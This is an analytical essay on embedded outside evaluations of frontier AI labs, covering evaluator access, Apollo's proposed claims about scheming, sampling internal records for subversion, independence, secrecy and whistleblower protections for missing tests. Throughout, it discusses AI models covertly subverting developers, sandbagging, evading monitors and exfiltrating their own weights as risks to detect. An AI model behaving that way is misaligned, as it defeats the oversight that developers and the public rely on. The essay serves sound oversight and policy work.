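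Transluce warned that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise, though they plausibly met the White House accord. OpenAI has called this arrangement a first phase, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

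Apollo's complaint is more serious because it concerns whether the work can reach a conclusion. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, in Apollo's view, its team could not see enough to produce an assessment that people should trust. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had limited the assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff.

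All four of OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. This is a sensible place to start after the Hugging Face breach, and it covers two of the framework's Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. But none of the published descriptions assigns an evaluator to ask which dangerous-capability tests OpenAI has rejected. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security, and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns.

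### Checking a company's safety claims

An evaluator with a desk, a badge and thousands of documents still has to decide what to do with them. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims that developers make about safety. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that it thinks a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue:

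1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Someone would notice if the model's reasoning turned to subversion.

This approach prevents a company from making a claim simply because it has not looked for evidence against it. If the company never searched its internal records for sabotage, it has no basis for the third claim, and the evaluator can say so. The same method could cover dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer would have to claim that its model could not take its own weights out of the company's servers, and the evaluator would try to disprove this.

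Outsiders may be well suited to this work even though they know less about any one training run. Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes different skills from building models. It also argues that a specialist group can spread the cost of those skills across several developers.

However, access may not give evaluators enough evidence to settle a claim. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and asks how to ensure that the companies' promises produce useful results. For the third claim, an evaluator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no subversion can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000. If the company has 10 million records, there could still be nearly 10,000 cases. The evaluator would need automated searches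 to find them, and would need to know how often those searches miss cases.

Which records an evaluator receives matters even more than how many. If OpenAI supplies records from only one part of one model's training, the evaluator can't learn from them what happened elsewhere. The evaluator can be honest about this by limiting its claims to what those records cover, but readers may remember only that outsiders found no problem.

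According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a third-party report should disclose the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. A report on an embedded assessment should also disclose which records the evaluator could not see and who chose the sample. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that findings must influence the company's decisions. Even a well-supported finding is of little use if it arrives after the launch and nobody has to respond to it.

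### Payment, secrecy and independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks that they have access equivalent to the company's highly privileged staff, direct communication with the board, and protection against retaliation. Its signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

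METR is nearly financially independent of AI companies. It takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Its funding comes from donors, with some from the UK institute and the EU's AI Office. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, whatever their results, and some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

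Other evaluators are less clearly independent. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Both firms may do excellent work, but neither seems to meet the Forum's condition comfortably. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under study, which addresses personal conflicts but not conflicts arising from an organisation's own business.

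An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. If Transluce publishes a harsh report in January, OpenAI could decide against the follow-up. METR's experience at Anthropic is encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. One case doesn't show that other companies would react the same way, and evaluators can't easily publicise a company's decision not to invite them.

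Secrecy remains the harder problem. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If it discovers that an internal model can evade every monitor, it will tell the directors, but the public may not find out. Telling the directors is much better than telling only the managers responsible for the launch, but if the directors do nothing, the agreement gives Transluce no way to warn anyone else about that model.

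### What employees can report

Employees know things that an evaluator may never find in the records, such as which tests a manager refused to fund. Under the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it is hardest to satisfy for a test that never happened, because there may be no document to find.

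Employees can also use their company's own channels. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection against retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the officer. In February 2026, it revised its policy on reporting and retaliation to match the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published the revision on March 24. Anthropic says the revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

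The informal route could be particularly useful when the company hasn't run a test it should have. An engineer who thinks the evidence on self-exfiltration is too weak may not know whether that breaks any rule, and may be reluctant to accuse colleagues formally. Asking a question is easier, and it gives the company a chance to run the test before the disagreement becomes a dispute.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company carries it out. Including concerns about implementation is valuable because employees can speak up even when no rule has been broken. But OpenAI's earlier treatment of departing staff makes some scepticism reasonable. Until May 2024, it asked them to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they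 had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers, such as Google and Meta, must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

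These protections cover only staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator on a biology team would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintains servers might not, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law. To be protected, staff must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. That list leaves out embedded evaluators. It also leaves out journalists, so the protections would not have covered the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter tests.

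### Is a missing test a reportable breach?

Most of these channels work well when a company has skipped a test it promised to run, but less well when it has avoided promising one.

| Rules | The company skips a test it promised | The company never promised the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A breach | A breach only if the company omits an assessment that its policy requires |
| OpenAI's framework | A breach | Not a breach, but staff can raise it as a concern about how the framework works |
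| California's SB 53 | A violation, if the test is in the published framework | Protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger |
| EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably a breach | Probably a breach if the company has not adequately assessed one of the four named dangers |

An OpenAI employee who learned that a manager had cancelled the required biology tests could report a clear violation, but one whose proposal for a self-exfiltration test was not adopted could not, because replication is a Research Category. Anthropic's employees would have a similar problem if they thought a test was too easy, because Anthropic's policy doesn't name the tests.

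SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. This requirement is awkward for the second employee, whose best evidence would come from the test that the company refused to run. Results from an earlier model, or from outside experiments like those of Air and colleagues, might be enough, but relying on them would be risky.

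The EU's rules are better in principle, because they require a company to assess loss of control even if its own framework doesn't mention it. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. But that protection may do little for an employee in San Francisco whose job falls under American law.

There is no well-known case in which an employee used one of these channels to report that a lab had decided not to test for a danger. Anthropic's 2024 disclosure of late and weak tests came from the company's own review. In the closest case, which is from another field, current and former Meta employees went to Congress claiming that lawyers had blocked research on children. OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers in October 2026 doesn't clearly qualify, because the company cited a breach of trust.

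The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, since internal reports are normally confidential. More evidence should come from California, where the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from 2027. That information will be more useful if it separates complaints about missing tests from complaints about ignored results.

Even without a change in the law, companies could let staff tell embedded evaluators about any dangerous-capability test that a manager refused, with the same protection against retaliation as for a formal report. The evaluators could then ask to see the proposal and the manager's reasons for refusing it, and publish how many such cases they found.
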